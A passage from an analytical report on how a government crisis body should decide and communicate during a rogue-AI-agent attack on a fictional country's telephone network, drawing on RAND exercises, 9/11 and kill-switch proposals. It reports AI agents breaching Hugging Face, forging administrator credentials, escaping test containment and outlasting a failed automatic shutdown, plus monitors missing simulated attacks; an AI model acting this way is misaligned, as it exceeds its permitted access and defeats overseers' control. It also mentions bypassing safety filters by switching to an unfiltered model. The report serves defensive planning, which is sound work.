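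The intake desk in the fictional country could repeat this mistake while following its rules exactly. Kan's government was setting zones around the plant, at 3, 10 and then 20 kilometres, and a forecast without doses did not help it choose a radius. A clerk who passed on only what was relevant to that decision would have withheld the forecast, though a mayor would have found an uncertain forecast, labelled as such, more useful than none. The desk therefore also needs to check whether a report suggests danger to people following an existing order. If it does, the desk needs permission to send the warning directly to the people affected, marked with its grade and what is missing from it.

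Every hour, someone who did not make the decision to withhold the reports should read the list of them. That person will not have time to check each report again, but can ask whether the reason for withholding it still applies, since a report that was irrelevant at four o'clock may matter at five.

### Genuine evidence that people call fake

By 13 November 2026 NewsGuard had identified 169 false claims about the Iran war, a growing number of which alleged that authentic material was AI-generated (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026, *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*). In March Netanyahu joked in a video about rumours that he was dead. Some people claimed that the video was AI-generated and that this proved he was dead. A detection company found no sign of AI, and other film and photographs of the same event showed that the video was genuine. Detection software performs poorly,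 so the other film and photographs were better evidence than the company's finding.

Synthetic media lets people caught on camera claim that the recording is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Brookings notes that some investigators have used supposed detection tools to dismiss authentic images from Iran as fake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) warns that societies can fail either by believing convincing fabrications or by believing nothing, including what is true. An adversary who cannot get a decision body to accept a false report may be satisfied if the body rejects true ones as well.

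In the fictional country, a night engineer might send the desk a video of a screen in a northern exchange, showing unrecognised accounts changing the routing tables. The telephone company replies that the video is AI-generated. The desk should log this reply as another report, with a source, a stated reason and a grade, because the company has an interest in the answer and may be relying on a status display that the agents control. A checker can ask the engineer for the original file and send a police officer to look at the screen with her.

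If the company's only reason for disputing the film is a detector's result, its reply should count for little. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of real clips would label 15 out of 300 real clips as fake. Until someone has checked at the exchange, the engineer's film should keep the grade it had before the company replied.

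## Choosing what to do while the facts are uncertain

Suppose that by six o'clock police officers have found dead telephones across the north of the fictional country, and an engineer at one exchange has watched unknown accounts change its routing tables. The ministers do not know who runs the agents, what the agents are for, or whether they will spread to the rest of the network. The damage may grow if the ministers wait for answers, but they may cause damage themselves if they act without them. Officials in several countries have rehearsed this choice in role-play.

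### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that RAND began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the US principals for two hours, without preparation, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts.

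In the first half, an attack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories for no known reason.

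The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response. Players said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, which makes a wrong guess more dangerous.

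They therefore wanted rapid attribution above all, but the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that they might not get it. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). When Hugging Face disclosed it, the company knew only that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* notes that OpenAI got in touch the same day to ask about the attack, not yet realising its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection eleven days after the first intrusion, even though it was willing to help and held records of its agents' activity. An attacker trying to stay hidden would presumably take longer to identify.

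Hugging Face's staff could have avoided one cause of delay. They tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack code, so they switched to a model they ran themselves. The fictional country's intake desk could also use its stored report-sorting model for this work, if staff choose one without such filters.

In the second half of the exercise, all four groups proposed responses that needed close coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications this coordination required. The format may explain why the others did not mention this. The players were together when the game began, and an expert briefed them, so nobody had to find a missing colleague or wonder whether the briefing was genuine.

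RAND's European branch later ran a different scenario in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second half, a rival developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring one company could no longer solve the problem.

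Nobody had settled in advance when such attacks would amount to a national crisis, and the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They did not know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Their only information about the model's dangers came from its developer. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product, which gives a cabinet a reason to keep doubting the evidence after it becomes strong.

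### What a two-hour role-play can show

A role-play can reveal a problem that planners had missed. The point about compromised telecommunications is sound whether one group raised it or all four did. But four runs are too few to estimate reliably how often real officials would think of it, since one group in four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The groups were also not a random sample, because RAND mostly invited people connected with AI policy or national security. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

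RAND has since gathered more evidence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 players, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports running hundreds of simulations. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they would not show that a proposed response works. Players in all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to counterattack the rogue agents, and their ideas included weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The exercise did not test whether such a weapon would stop the agents or what it would do to hospitals. RAND wrote the story's ending to study the risk of a rogue AI, so the ending is not evidence that a rogue AI would be the most likely culprit in a real attack.

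The finding about attribution is stronger. It came up in every run, and it does not depend on the players' skill, because a real government cannot treat the same country as both an enemy and a partner in the same week.

### Steps that suit every explanation

A no-regret action is a step worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis is true. RAND's players named three: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centres doesn't really belong with the other two. An unused plan does little harm, but a data centre may hold a hospital's records, and a government would regret disconnecting it if the crisis turned out to come from a faulty software update.

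The fictional country's staff can test each proposal by asking which explanation would make the government wish it had not acted.

| Action | When the government would regret it |
|---|---|
| Copy the logs and the agents' software to a computer off the network | Hardly ever, since it costs only staff time |
| Put hospitals on their backup lines | If nobody has tested those lines |
| Suspend the accounts that the cloud company cannot match to a customer | If some belong to a genuine customer with poor paperwork |
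| Isolate the northern exchanges | If the cause is an ordinary fault that isolation would make worse |
| Publicly blame a foreign state | Under every explanation but one |

Copying the logs comes first because it also preserves the evidence for attribution, which a shutdown might destroy. Suspending accounts is attractive because it is narrower than closing a data centre and would do much less harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers and cannot be shut down at a single point. It describes a Salesforce product that can stop one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. Suspending accounts might not be enough, though, because OpenAI's agents forged their own administrator credentials in July, and agents that can do that will not stay inside the accounts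 that staff know about.

### Matching the evidence to what the body can undo

Most useful steps carry some risk of regret, so the body should also require stronger evidence for an action the more it costs and the harder it is to undo.

Let *p* be the chance that the agents will cause a loss *L* if the body does nothing, and let *C* be the cost of an action that would prevent the loss. If the body acts, it incurs *C* whether or not the agents were dangerous. If it does nothing, it loses *p* × *L* on average, so acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

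Suppose that isolating the northern exchanges for six hours would do 1 unit of harm, counting missed emergency calls and lost business, and that losing the national telephone network for weeks would do 50 units. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2% (1 ÷ 50). Permanently shutting down the affected exchanges and replacing their equipment might do 30 units of harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 60% (30 ÷ 50).

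The probability here is the chance of the larger loss, which is lower than the chance that a report is true. The driver's report from the north raised the chance of an outage there to about 75%. If one in five outages would spread to the whole country, the chance of the national loss is 15%. That is easily high enough to justify six hours of isolation but far too low to justify a permanent shutdown.

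A body that follows the rule will often act unnecessarily. At a chance of exactly 2%, it would isolate the exchanges needlessly 49 times out of 50. That is still correct on these figures, because failing to isolate them the one time it was needed would do so much harm. But each needless isolation makes people less willing to accept the next, and the body should include that when it estimates the harm of isolating.

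Gruetzemacher appears to set a stricter standard for the most drastic measures. He sorts containment into three classes: steps that affect at most one data centre, restrictions on networks and computing, and the emergency shutdown of power and production. He argues that the last class requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real. A national shutdown might do nearly as much harm as the threat itself, in which case *C* ÷ *L* would be close to 100% and the threshold would also be near-certainty. If the threatened loss were ten times the cost of the shutdown, a 10% probability would be enough.

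A very large figure for the loss can therefore justify almost anything. If a minister put the loss at 5,000 instead of 50, the permanent shutdown would pass at a probability of 0.6%. Members who propose such a figure should have to show step by step how the loss would come about, with the same care they would give to evidence about the agents.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Actions often prevent only part of the loss. If isolation would prevent half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4%. A permanent shutdown that prevented half the loss would save at most 25 and cost 30, so the body should reject it even if it were certain of the danger.

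The simple rule also compares each action only with doing nothing. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a loss of 50. Isolation costs 1 and prevents half the loss, while a permanent shutdown costs 30 and prevents all of it. Doing nothing costs 45 on average, so the shutdown passes the test. But isolation costs only 23.5 on average (1 plus half of 45), the lowest of the three.

A temporary action also gives the body time to learn more. The table compares three choices, assuming that isolation holds off the whole loss for six hours and that engineers can establish the facts in that time.

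| Choice | Average cost if the chance of the loss is 30% | Average cost if it is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 | 35 |
| Shut down permanently now | 30 | 30 |
| Isolate for six hours, then shut down only if engineers confirm the threat | 10 | 22 |

At 70%, the body would shut the exchanges down at once under the simple rule, although isolating them first saves 8 units on average. This advantage shrinks if the engineers can be wrong, but it does not disappear. If they reach the right answer nine times in ten, the last row becomes about 13 and 24. The advantage would disappear if the body learned nothing new from six hours of investigation, so the members should ask the engineers what they expect to find before committing the time.

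Waiting without isolating anything lets any damage continue. Suppose that if the threat is real, a tenth of the loss occurs in each hour of delay. At a 30% chance that it is real, an hour's discussion adds an average loss of 1.5 (0.3 × 5), which is more than the loss from isolating. Waiting unprotected would make sense only if an answer were due within about 40 minutes.

The choice depends heavily on how fast the damage is growing, but ministers may never discuss that speed openly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' recommendations varied with how much time they thought they had. The chair could therefore ask the engineers to estimate the agents' speed before anyone proposes an action.

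Seven ministers will rarely agree on a probability, but often they don't need to. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends robust solutions, meaning choices that turn out acceptably under many different models of the world. If the ministers' estimates run from 5% to 50%, all of them are above the 2% that would justify isolating the exchanges and below the 60% that would justify a permanent shutdown. The body can then isolate the exchanges without agreeing on a probability. Disagreement matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, and it is then useful to ask what evidence would move them to the same side.

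The side effects of emergency measures are easier to estimate beforehand. RAND's players wanted to know those of the measures they were considering, and nobody could tell them. The fictional country already has a printed list of prepared orders, and staff could add the estimated side effects to each after asking the companies and hospitals concerned. A minister with a stake in the decision would also find it harder to distort an estimate made in a quiet month.

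### Triggers fixed in advance, or judgement on the day

A trigger is a written condition that starts a stated action without another vote. OpenAI adopted one after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when a model seems likely to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

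The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by making uncertainty a reason to pause. In July, OpenAI's staff knew of suspicious activity and let the tests resume. Axios reports OpenAI's estimate that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate knowing what the agents had done, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar case. Pausing by default also suits a company better than a country, because pausing a test takes time and money, while a needless pause in telephone service may lead to deaths.

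A trigger works only if a person or system notices that its condition has been met. Axios reports that in tests of monitoring for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten attempts, and the monitors caught only eight every time.

The strongest argument for triggers is that they save time. On the figures above, an hour spent discussing whether to isolate the exchanges does more harm than isolating them, and ministers can discuss it while the exchanges are isolated. Triggers also work for people who are cut off. An engineer with no working telephone can still read a printed condition and, if authority has been delegated to her in advance, act on it alone.

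Planners can easily write a trigger that nobody could apply in time. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario would pass the ten-death threshold on the first day. But the secretary would also have to determine that an AI system had caused them, which the players did not learn for a week.

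The bill's other criteria, such as an AI system sabotaging an order to shut it down, don't require deaths, but applying them still depends on knowing what the system did. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and the intrusions of 2026 began in tests. It defines structured testing as requiring a controlled environment, so the exclusion probably wouldn't cover agents that had escaped from one, although a company's lawyers could dispute that. The power applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. It would be of little use against the freely downloadable model in the European exercise.

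British proposals leave more to judgement. Alex Sobel's amendment to a cyber security bill would allow regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister could use this power in a crisis that planners had not foreseen, but would also face the debate that delayed the European players, over whether the events amounted to an emergency.

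An adversary who learns a trigger can exploit it. Suppose the fictional country isolates exchanges whenever staff find tampering at three of them within an hour. An intruder who takes control of two an hour would never set off the trigger and would control 48 after a day. An intruder who wants the north cut off could tamper openly with three exchanges, and the government would isolate the region. Each six hours of isolation does 1 unit of harm, so an intruder who kept triggering isolations would cause 4 units a day. In less than two weeks, the isolations would do as much harm as the loss they were meant to prevent.

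Honest people also change their behaviour around a trigger. On 4 January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that automatically paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The rule closed the market that day, and again on 7 January within half an hour of opening. The second closure apparently happened in part because investors hurried to sell before they were locked in. The regulator abandoned the rule that evening.

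A trigger is harder to exploit if it counts events over two periods, so that an intruder who slows down to avoid the hourly limit reaches the weekly one. It also helps if the trigger relies on what staff at an exchange see directly, much as the 1980 rule let SAC raise its alert on direct sensor data, or if it expires after a few uses. The country's rules might look like this.

| What people on site find | What happens without a vote | Limit |
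|---|---|---|
| Agents that a company cannot match to any customer | Duty officers and the control rooms confer within 15 minutes | None, because talking is cheap |
| Tampering at two exchanges within a day | The seven seats meet, and the company copies its logs | None |
| Tampering at three exchanges within an hour, or at ten within a week | The company isolates those exchanges for six hours | Three periods in a row, and then the body must vote |
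| Anything that might call for a permanent shutdown | Nothing beyond the steps above | Only the full body can decide |

An intruder who took control of two exchanges an hour would now trigger the weekly count in the fifth hour. One who took nine a week would still not trigger it, and would control 36 after four weeks unless the monthly comparison with the offline baseline revealed the changes.

The top two rows would have spared the European players much of their debate, because they set when people must talk but leave the conclusions open. The bottom row leaves irreversible acts to judgement, since isolation has already given people time to think. People also have only their judgement when events fit none of the rows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a role-play about a possible loss of control, after which one participant said that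 there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. He is probably right, but a table like the one above needs to cover only the first few hours.

Gruetzemacher bases the choice between automatic and deliberate action on the type of incident. He recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those in electricity grids, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, and deliberate escalation with rising levels of authority for a hostile AI that adapts to each countermeasure. This makes sense in principle, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of incident it is. Decision bodies can still sort actions by how easy they are to undo.

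### Containment that cuts the body's own links

Ordering networks disconnected or data centres shut can also cut communication between the organisations handling the emergency, a danger not included in the arithmetic so far. On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread through computers in England's National Health Service. Britain's National Audit Office later found that many local organisations could not exchange emails with the national bodies in charge, because the malware had infected their systems or they had shut down their own email as a precaution. Staff shared information on their personal phones instead.

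In the fictional country, an order to shut down the cloud company would stop the agents running there. It would also end the ministers' video service, blank the status displays at both sites, and perhaps stop the mobile network. The ministers would then be unable to learn whether the order had worked or to tell anyone to reverse it. The agents might be less affected than the ministers if they had already copied themselves elsewhere.

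Suppose that a hurried isolation order has a 30% chance of cutting the body's own links, and that losing them would do 10 units of harm. This risk adds 3 units to the order's expected harm, bringing it to 4 and raising the order's threshold from 2% to 8%. Twenty minutes of preparation would remove most of the added harm. Even if the threat were certain, that delay would do about 1.7 units of harm at the rate of damage assumed earlier, so preparing first is worthwhile. The steps go in this order.

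1. Mark on the dependency map everything that the order would switch off, including the lines on which companies and ministries receive orders.
2. Move the members to a channel that does not depend on any of it, and count a quorum there.
3. Place someone with an independent radio at each site that will carry out the order, so that a person can report the result and reconnect the equipment by hand.
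4. Send the orders for the next several hours, each with a start time and an expiry time, before anything goes dark.
5. Copy the logs, print the latest readings, and warn hospitals and the emergency services.
6. Isolate one exchange and check every link. Then isolate the rest, and leave until last whatever the body's own messages pass through.

The members should carry out these steps over channels that the agents cannot read. An intruder who read a warning sent to forty hospitals on the ordinary network would learn what was coming and when, so the warning comes late in the list and should go by police radio.

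If the agents could do the whole damage in an hour, a twenty-minute delay would do more harm than it prevented once the chance of the loss passed about 18%, and the body should then cut first and repair its communications afterwards. Triggers leave no time for preparation, so staff should work through the map when they write each one, and allow automatic isolation only of equipment that the body can do without.

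The orders also have to specify what happens if the body stops communicating. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should keep containment in place until they have removed the threat, because an AI system may leave dormant copies that restart when the networks return. He also wants circuit breakers to leave systems disconnected if they fail or an intruder compromises them. If the same rules applied to telephone exchanges, a fault in a minister's radio could leave the north without telephones indefinitely.

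What staff should do by default when they lose contact depends on the action. A six-hour isolation usually rests on thin evidence, and it does more harm as batteries run down and medicines run short. If the harm doubled with each further six hours, a 15% chance of losing 50 units, an expected loss of 7.5, would justify a third period, which does 4 units of harm, but not a fourth, which does 8. The exchanges should therefore reconnect after the third period unless engineers on site can still see tampering. A permanent shutdown requires much stronger evidence, so staff who lose contact after carrying one out should leave the equipment off until they receive a genuine order to restart it.

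## Getting orders carried out and public statements believed

An order to isolate the northern exchanges has no effect until an engineer receives it, understands it and disconnects the right equipment. A decision body can lose track of its order before that happens. On the morning of 11 September 2001, senior officials in the United States were on a conference call, but an order from the vice president still did not reach the fighter pilots.

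### The morning of 11 September 2001

Hijackers seized four airliners on the morning of 11 September 2001. They flew American 11 and United 175 into the World Trade Center in New York at 8.46 and 9.03, and American 77 into the Pentagon just before 9.38. United 93 crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03 after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement from the official inquiry, reconstructs the government's response from tapes and logs.

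Controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew which aircraft were missing, and NORAD had the fighters. By 9.30 the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon had each started a separate conference. The Pentagon's call lasted more than eight hours, and the president, the vice president and the secretary of defence took part at various points. The FAA was not on the call at first, because operators had equipment trouble and could not find secure numbers. NORAD asked three times before 10.03 whether the FAA was there. The FAA representative who joined at 10.17 had no responsibility for hijackings, no access to the agency's leaders and none of their information.

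FAA headquarters had known since 9.34 that United 93 might have a bomb on board. At 9.49 a manager at the agency's command centre asked whether to request fighters, and the official at headquarters replied that everybody had "just left the room". Nobody at headquarters told the military about the flight. NORAD's north-east sector, which directed the fighters, first heard of United 93 four minutes after it had crashed. The Secret Service offered another route, because it was talking to the FAA and passing what it learned to the White House shelter. A duty officer who finds an essential agency missing from a call should ask everyone on the line who else is in touch with it.

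Meanwhile, at 9.21, more than half an hour after American 11 had crashed, an FAA centre told the sector that the aircraft was still flying and was heading for Washington. The 9/11 Commission could not trace the source of this report. The sector launched fighters from Langley, in Virginia, to get between the reported aircraft and the capital. The order gave no target location or distance, and the lead pilot and a local controller thought that a standard departure plan had replaced it, so the fighters flew east over the ocean. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon. The sector had learned only at 9.34 that American 77 was missing, by chance, when it rang another FAA centre about American 11.

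President Bush was visiting a school in Florida. He and Vice President Cheney had no open line and spoke in a series of separate calls, and Cheney had to wait for a connection in the tunnel to the shelter. Both men remembered a call at about ten o'clock in which Bush approved shooting down hijacked aircraft. The Commission found no document confirming the call, though the records are incomplete. Between 10.10 and 10.15 an aide asked Cheney for permission to engage an aircraft 80 miles away, and Cheney gave it. A senior official in the room, who had heard no earlier conversation about this, suggested that he check with the president, and Cheney did so at 10.18. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service's display was showing its projected path.

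The authorisation changed as it travelled.

| Who held it | Time | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheney, in the shelter | 10.10 to 10.15 | Engaging the incoming aircraft |
| White House officer, to the Pentagon | 10.14 to 10.19 | Engaging it if the fighters could verify that it was hijacked |
| NORAD's regional commander, by chat message to the sector | 10.31 | Shooting down suspicious aircraft that did not respond |
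| Pilots from Langley | All morning | Identifying an aircraft's type and tail number |
| Pilots from Andrews, near Washington | From 10.42 | Shooting at the lead pilot's discretion |

The sector's commander did not pass the order on because he did not understand its implications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. At 10.39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defence, that the pilots had their instructions and had "already taken a couple of aircraft out". Rumsfeld had asked whether the order had reached the aircraft, and said he could not confirm that any planes had been shot down. The Andrews pilots got much looser orders through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Neither Bush nor Cheney knew that these fighters had taken off, and two groups of armed aircraft were soon circling Washington under different rules.

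The lost order probably made no difference to United 93, which would have reached Washington between 10.13 and 10.23, before the sector had any authority to shoot. Delivering every order might even have done harm, because at about 10.30 Cheney authorised an attack on another aircraft, reportedly five to ten miles away, that turned out to be a medical helicopter.

At about 9.42 that morning, Ben Sliney, who ran operations at the FAA's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 did so without incident. His order could mean only one thing, and it went out over radio links that controllers and pilots used all day. It was also easier to obey than an order to shoot down an airliner, because landing is a normal part of a pilot's job.

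### The form of an order

The fictional country's order to the telephone company might read like this:

> Message 7. Isolate the northern exchanges (list number 211) from 18.40 to 00.40. This replaces message 5. If you hear nothing more, reconnect at 00.40 unless your engineers on site can still see tampering. Pair 9, tag 518. Read back.

The message number shows which order is the latest. According to the 9/11 Commission's notes, officials on the Pentagon's call were told at 10.45 on 11 September to "hold off" on Defcon 3, a raised state of military readiness, and a minute later somebody reinstated it. Anyone who received those two messages in the wrong order would have stood down. Numbers also reveal gaps, so an engineer who has messages 6 and 8 knows to ask for message 7. It would have helped the Langley pilots, who had to guess which instruction was in force, if each order had named the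 message it replaced.

A short order has fewer conditions that someone could drop when passing it on. The version that reached the Pentagon required a hijacking to be verified, but the chat message no longer did. The printed list of prepared orders helps because the sender and the engineer can both look up number 211 and find the same full wording. The tag must cover the message number and the times as well as the list number, or an intruder could alter them undetected. In the pocket-calculator scheme, each extra figure requires one more secret multiplier.

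If the line fails, the engineer can follow the order's expiry time and its instructions for what to do if she hears nothing. Without them, she would have to guess whether the ministers had changed their minds, lost telephone service or forgotten her.

In a read-back, the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can check what was understood. Staff in the north-east sector repeated the shoot-down message to one another, and one said "copy that", but they did not pass the order on because they were unsure what a pilot should do about it. A useful read-back therefore includes the action. The engineer might say, "At 18.40 we disconnect exchanges three, five and eight, and the emergency number stays on." If the ministers meant all eleven northern exchanges, they would notice the mistake at once. Repeating a report to the person who made it catches other errors too. The 9/11 Commission's *911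 Report* traces a report that day of a threat to Air Force One to a misunderstanding in the White House Situation Room.

An order should pass through as few people as possible. If each of five people passes on the full meaning nine times in ten, the order arrives intact only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The body should send the order straight to the engineer, with copies to the ministry and the company's managers. Without the copies, it would repeat the mistake made with the Andrews fighters, when the rest of the chain did not know about their orders.

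### The two generals problem

Even a well-written order can get lost, and so can the read-back. Computer scientists illustrate this problem with the two generals paradox, which the database researcher Jim Gray named in 1978. Two allied generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy town. If they attack together they will win, but if one attacks alone he will lose his army. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

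The first general sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows it arrived, so the second general sends an acknowledgement. But the second general will not attack unless he knows that his acknowledgement arrived. The first can acknowledge it, but then he does not know whether that message arrived.

No number of messages can guarantee that two generals attack together if the enemy might capture any messenger. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and take the plan that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Because the plan is guaranteed to work, the other general must also attack either way. The generals could therefore leave out the last message and still succeed, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages. They can be certain of acting together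 only if they agreed to do so before they separated.

Both generals are honest, unlike some of those in the Byzantine problem, and the messengers are the only weakness. Better authentication cannot help.

The proof rules out certainty on both sides, but an emergency body can usually manage without it. The telephone engineer isolates the exchanges as soon as she has a genuine order, without waiting to learn whether her read-back arrived. The ministers treat the isolation as unconfirmed until they hear from her. The expiry time limits how long the doubt lasts, because after 00.40 the exchanges should be either reconnected or still off for the one reason the order allows.

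Some actions need several parties to move together. For example, three companies may have to cut off the agents at the same moment so that the agents cannot escape from one company to another. The order should then set a start time far enough ahead for it to be sent several times. The ministers must also decide beforehand whether two companies should go ahead without the third, since no exchange of messages can guarantee that all three will act.

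### Sending an order more than once

Suppose any message, including a read-back, gets through 70% of the time, and the receiver reads back every copy of an order that arrives. If the sender transmits the order once, the order and its read-back both get through only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the sender transmits it four times, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 99.2% (1 − 0.3⁴).

| Times the sender tries | Order arrives | Sender hears a read-back | If the sender hears nothing, chance that the order arrived anyway |
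|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 74% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 88% |

The last column matters most to ministers. When four attempts have brought no answer, the company has the order in seven cases out of eight and may already be acting on it, though ministers may conclude that it is ignoring them. They should avoid sending a different order that would be dangerous if the company carried out both.

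The engineer will often receive several copies of the same message. She should answer each one but act only once, using the message number to recognize duplicates. Otherwise a power company told four times to cut supply by 5% might cut it by 20%.

These odds assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but bad lines usually stay bad for a while. Suppose the overall success rate is still 70%, but one time in ten the line is dead for the whole hour. Sending the order four times in that hour then gets it through only about 90% of the time. Adding a police driver who reaches the company nine times in ten would raise that to 99%. The sender should therefore spread the attempts over time and, where possible, over the fallback channels.

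### Telling an AI company to stop a model

In the fictional country, the ministers might want an AI company to stop the model that runs the agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, explains that the software checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output from the model, and refuses if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room works again.

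This design avoids the two generals problem because the agent must keep getting permission and stops when it fails to get it, so a stop order does not have to reach it. A hospital that relied on the model would need a different default.

The 35-second halt begins only after an alert and a check for false alarms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the halt makes up about 1% of the delay. Detection can take much longer. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, eleven days after it began.

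The halt can fail as well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that an agent that was not supposed to have internet access reached a public chatbot during a test on 20 September, through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI announced Control Room after this, so the failure does not show that the new system is slow. But acknowledging an alert, like repeating an order, does not stop anything, and somebody has to check afterwards that the job has ended.

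A government order would add steps. The ministers have to meet and vote, and the company has to check that the order is genuine. The company would also have to work out which jobs to stop, because Control Room stops jobs by their identification numbers and the ministers would know only that agents were in the telephone network. The 35-second figure applies only to research. OpenAI runs its public services on a separate, more centralised set-up with its own means of withdrawing a model, 凤凰网 reports.

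Stopping the model would not undo what the agents had already done. Programs they had installed on the telephone company's computers would keep running, stolen passwords would still work, and the company running the model could not shut down a copy on somebody else's computers. The ministers should ask the telephone engineers what they see, because the company running the model can confirm only that its own computers have stopped producing output.

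Before a crisis, each large AI company could agree with the government on a few numbered orders to halt, for example, one customer's account, one model, or all agent services, and estimate the side effects of each. It could also name people to answer at any hour and test how long a halt takes from the first phone call.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Shortly after 8.07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning included an instruction to take shelter and the words "This is not a drill". Hawaii's emergency agency had sent it by mistake during a drill at a change of shift. A supervisor had played a recording that imitated a call from the military and included the word "exercise" several times, but also the phrase "this is not a drill". An officer who said he had not heard "exercise" chose the live alert from a menu and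 clicked to confirm.

The agency's managers knew within minutes that there was no missile, and told the governor. At 8.12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not notify people whose phones had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8.20. The governor posted one at 8.24, and later admitted that he had not known his Twitter password. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, so staff had to write one, and they consulted FEMA about using the alert system to send it. The correction reached people's phones at 8.45.

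In 1971 the national warning centre took forty minutes to cancel a false alert, and another false alert took almost as long to cancel. Transmission did not cause either delay. An emergency body should store a correction beside every prepared alert and let the same officer send both without asking anyone. Wrongly cancelling a true alert does much more harm than leaving a false one in place, so the officer should be able to cancel only alerts that the same desk sent by mistake.

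### Current guidance in Britain and the United States

The operating model published by Government Communications, the British government's communications profession, sets out who speaks for the government at three levels of emergency. At the first, such as local flooding, the responsible department leads and the prime minister's office signs off. At the second, such as a terrorist attack, the prime minister's office gives political direction and the Cabinet Office coordinates. A nationwide power failure would be a third-level emergency, in which the most senior communications official takes operational command of a single hub.

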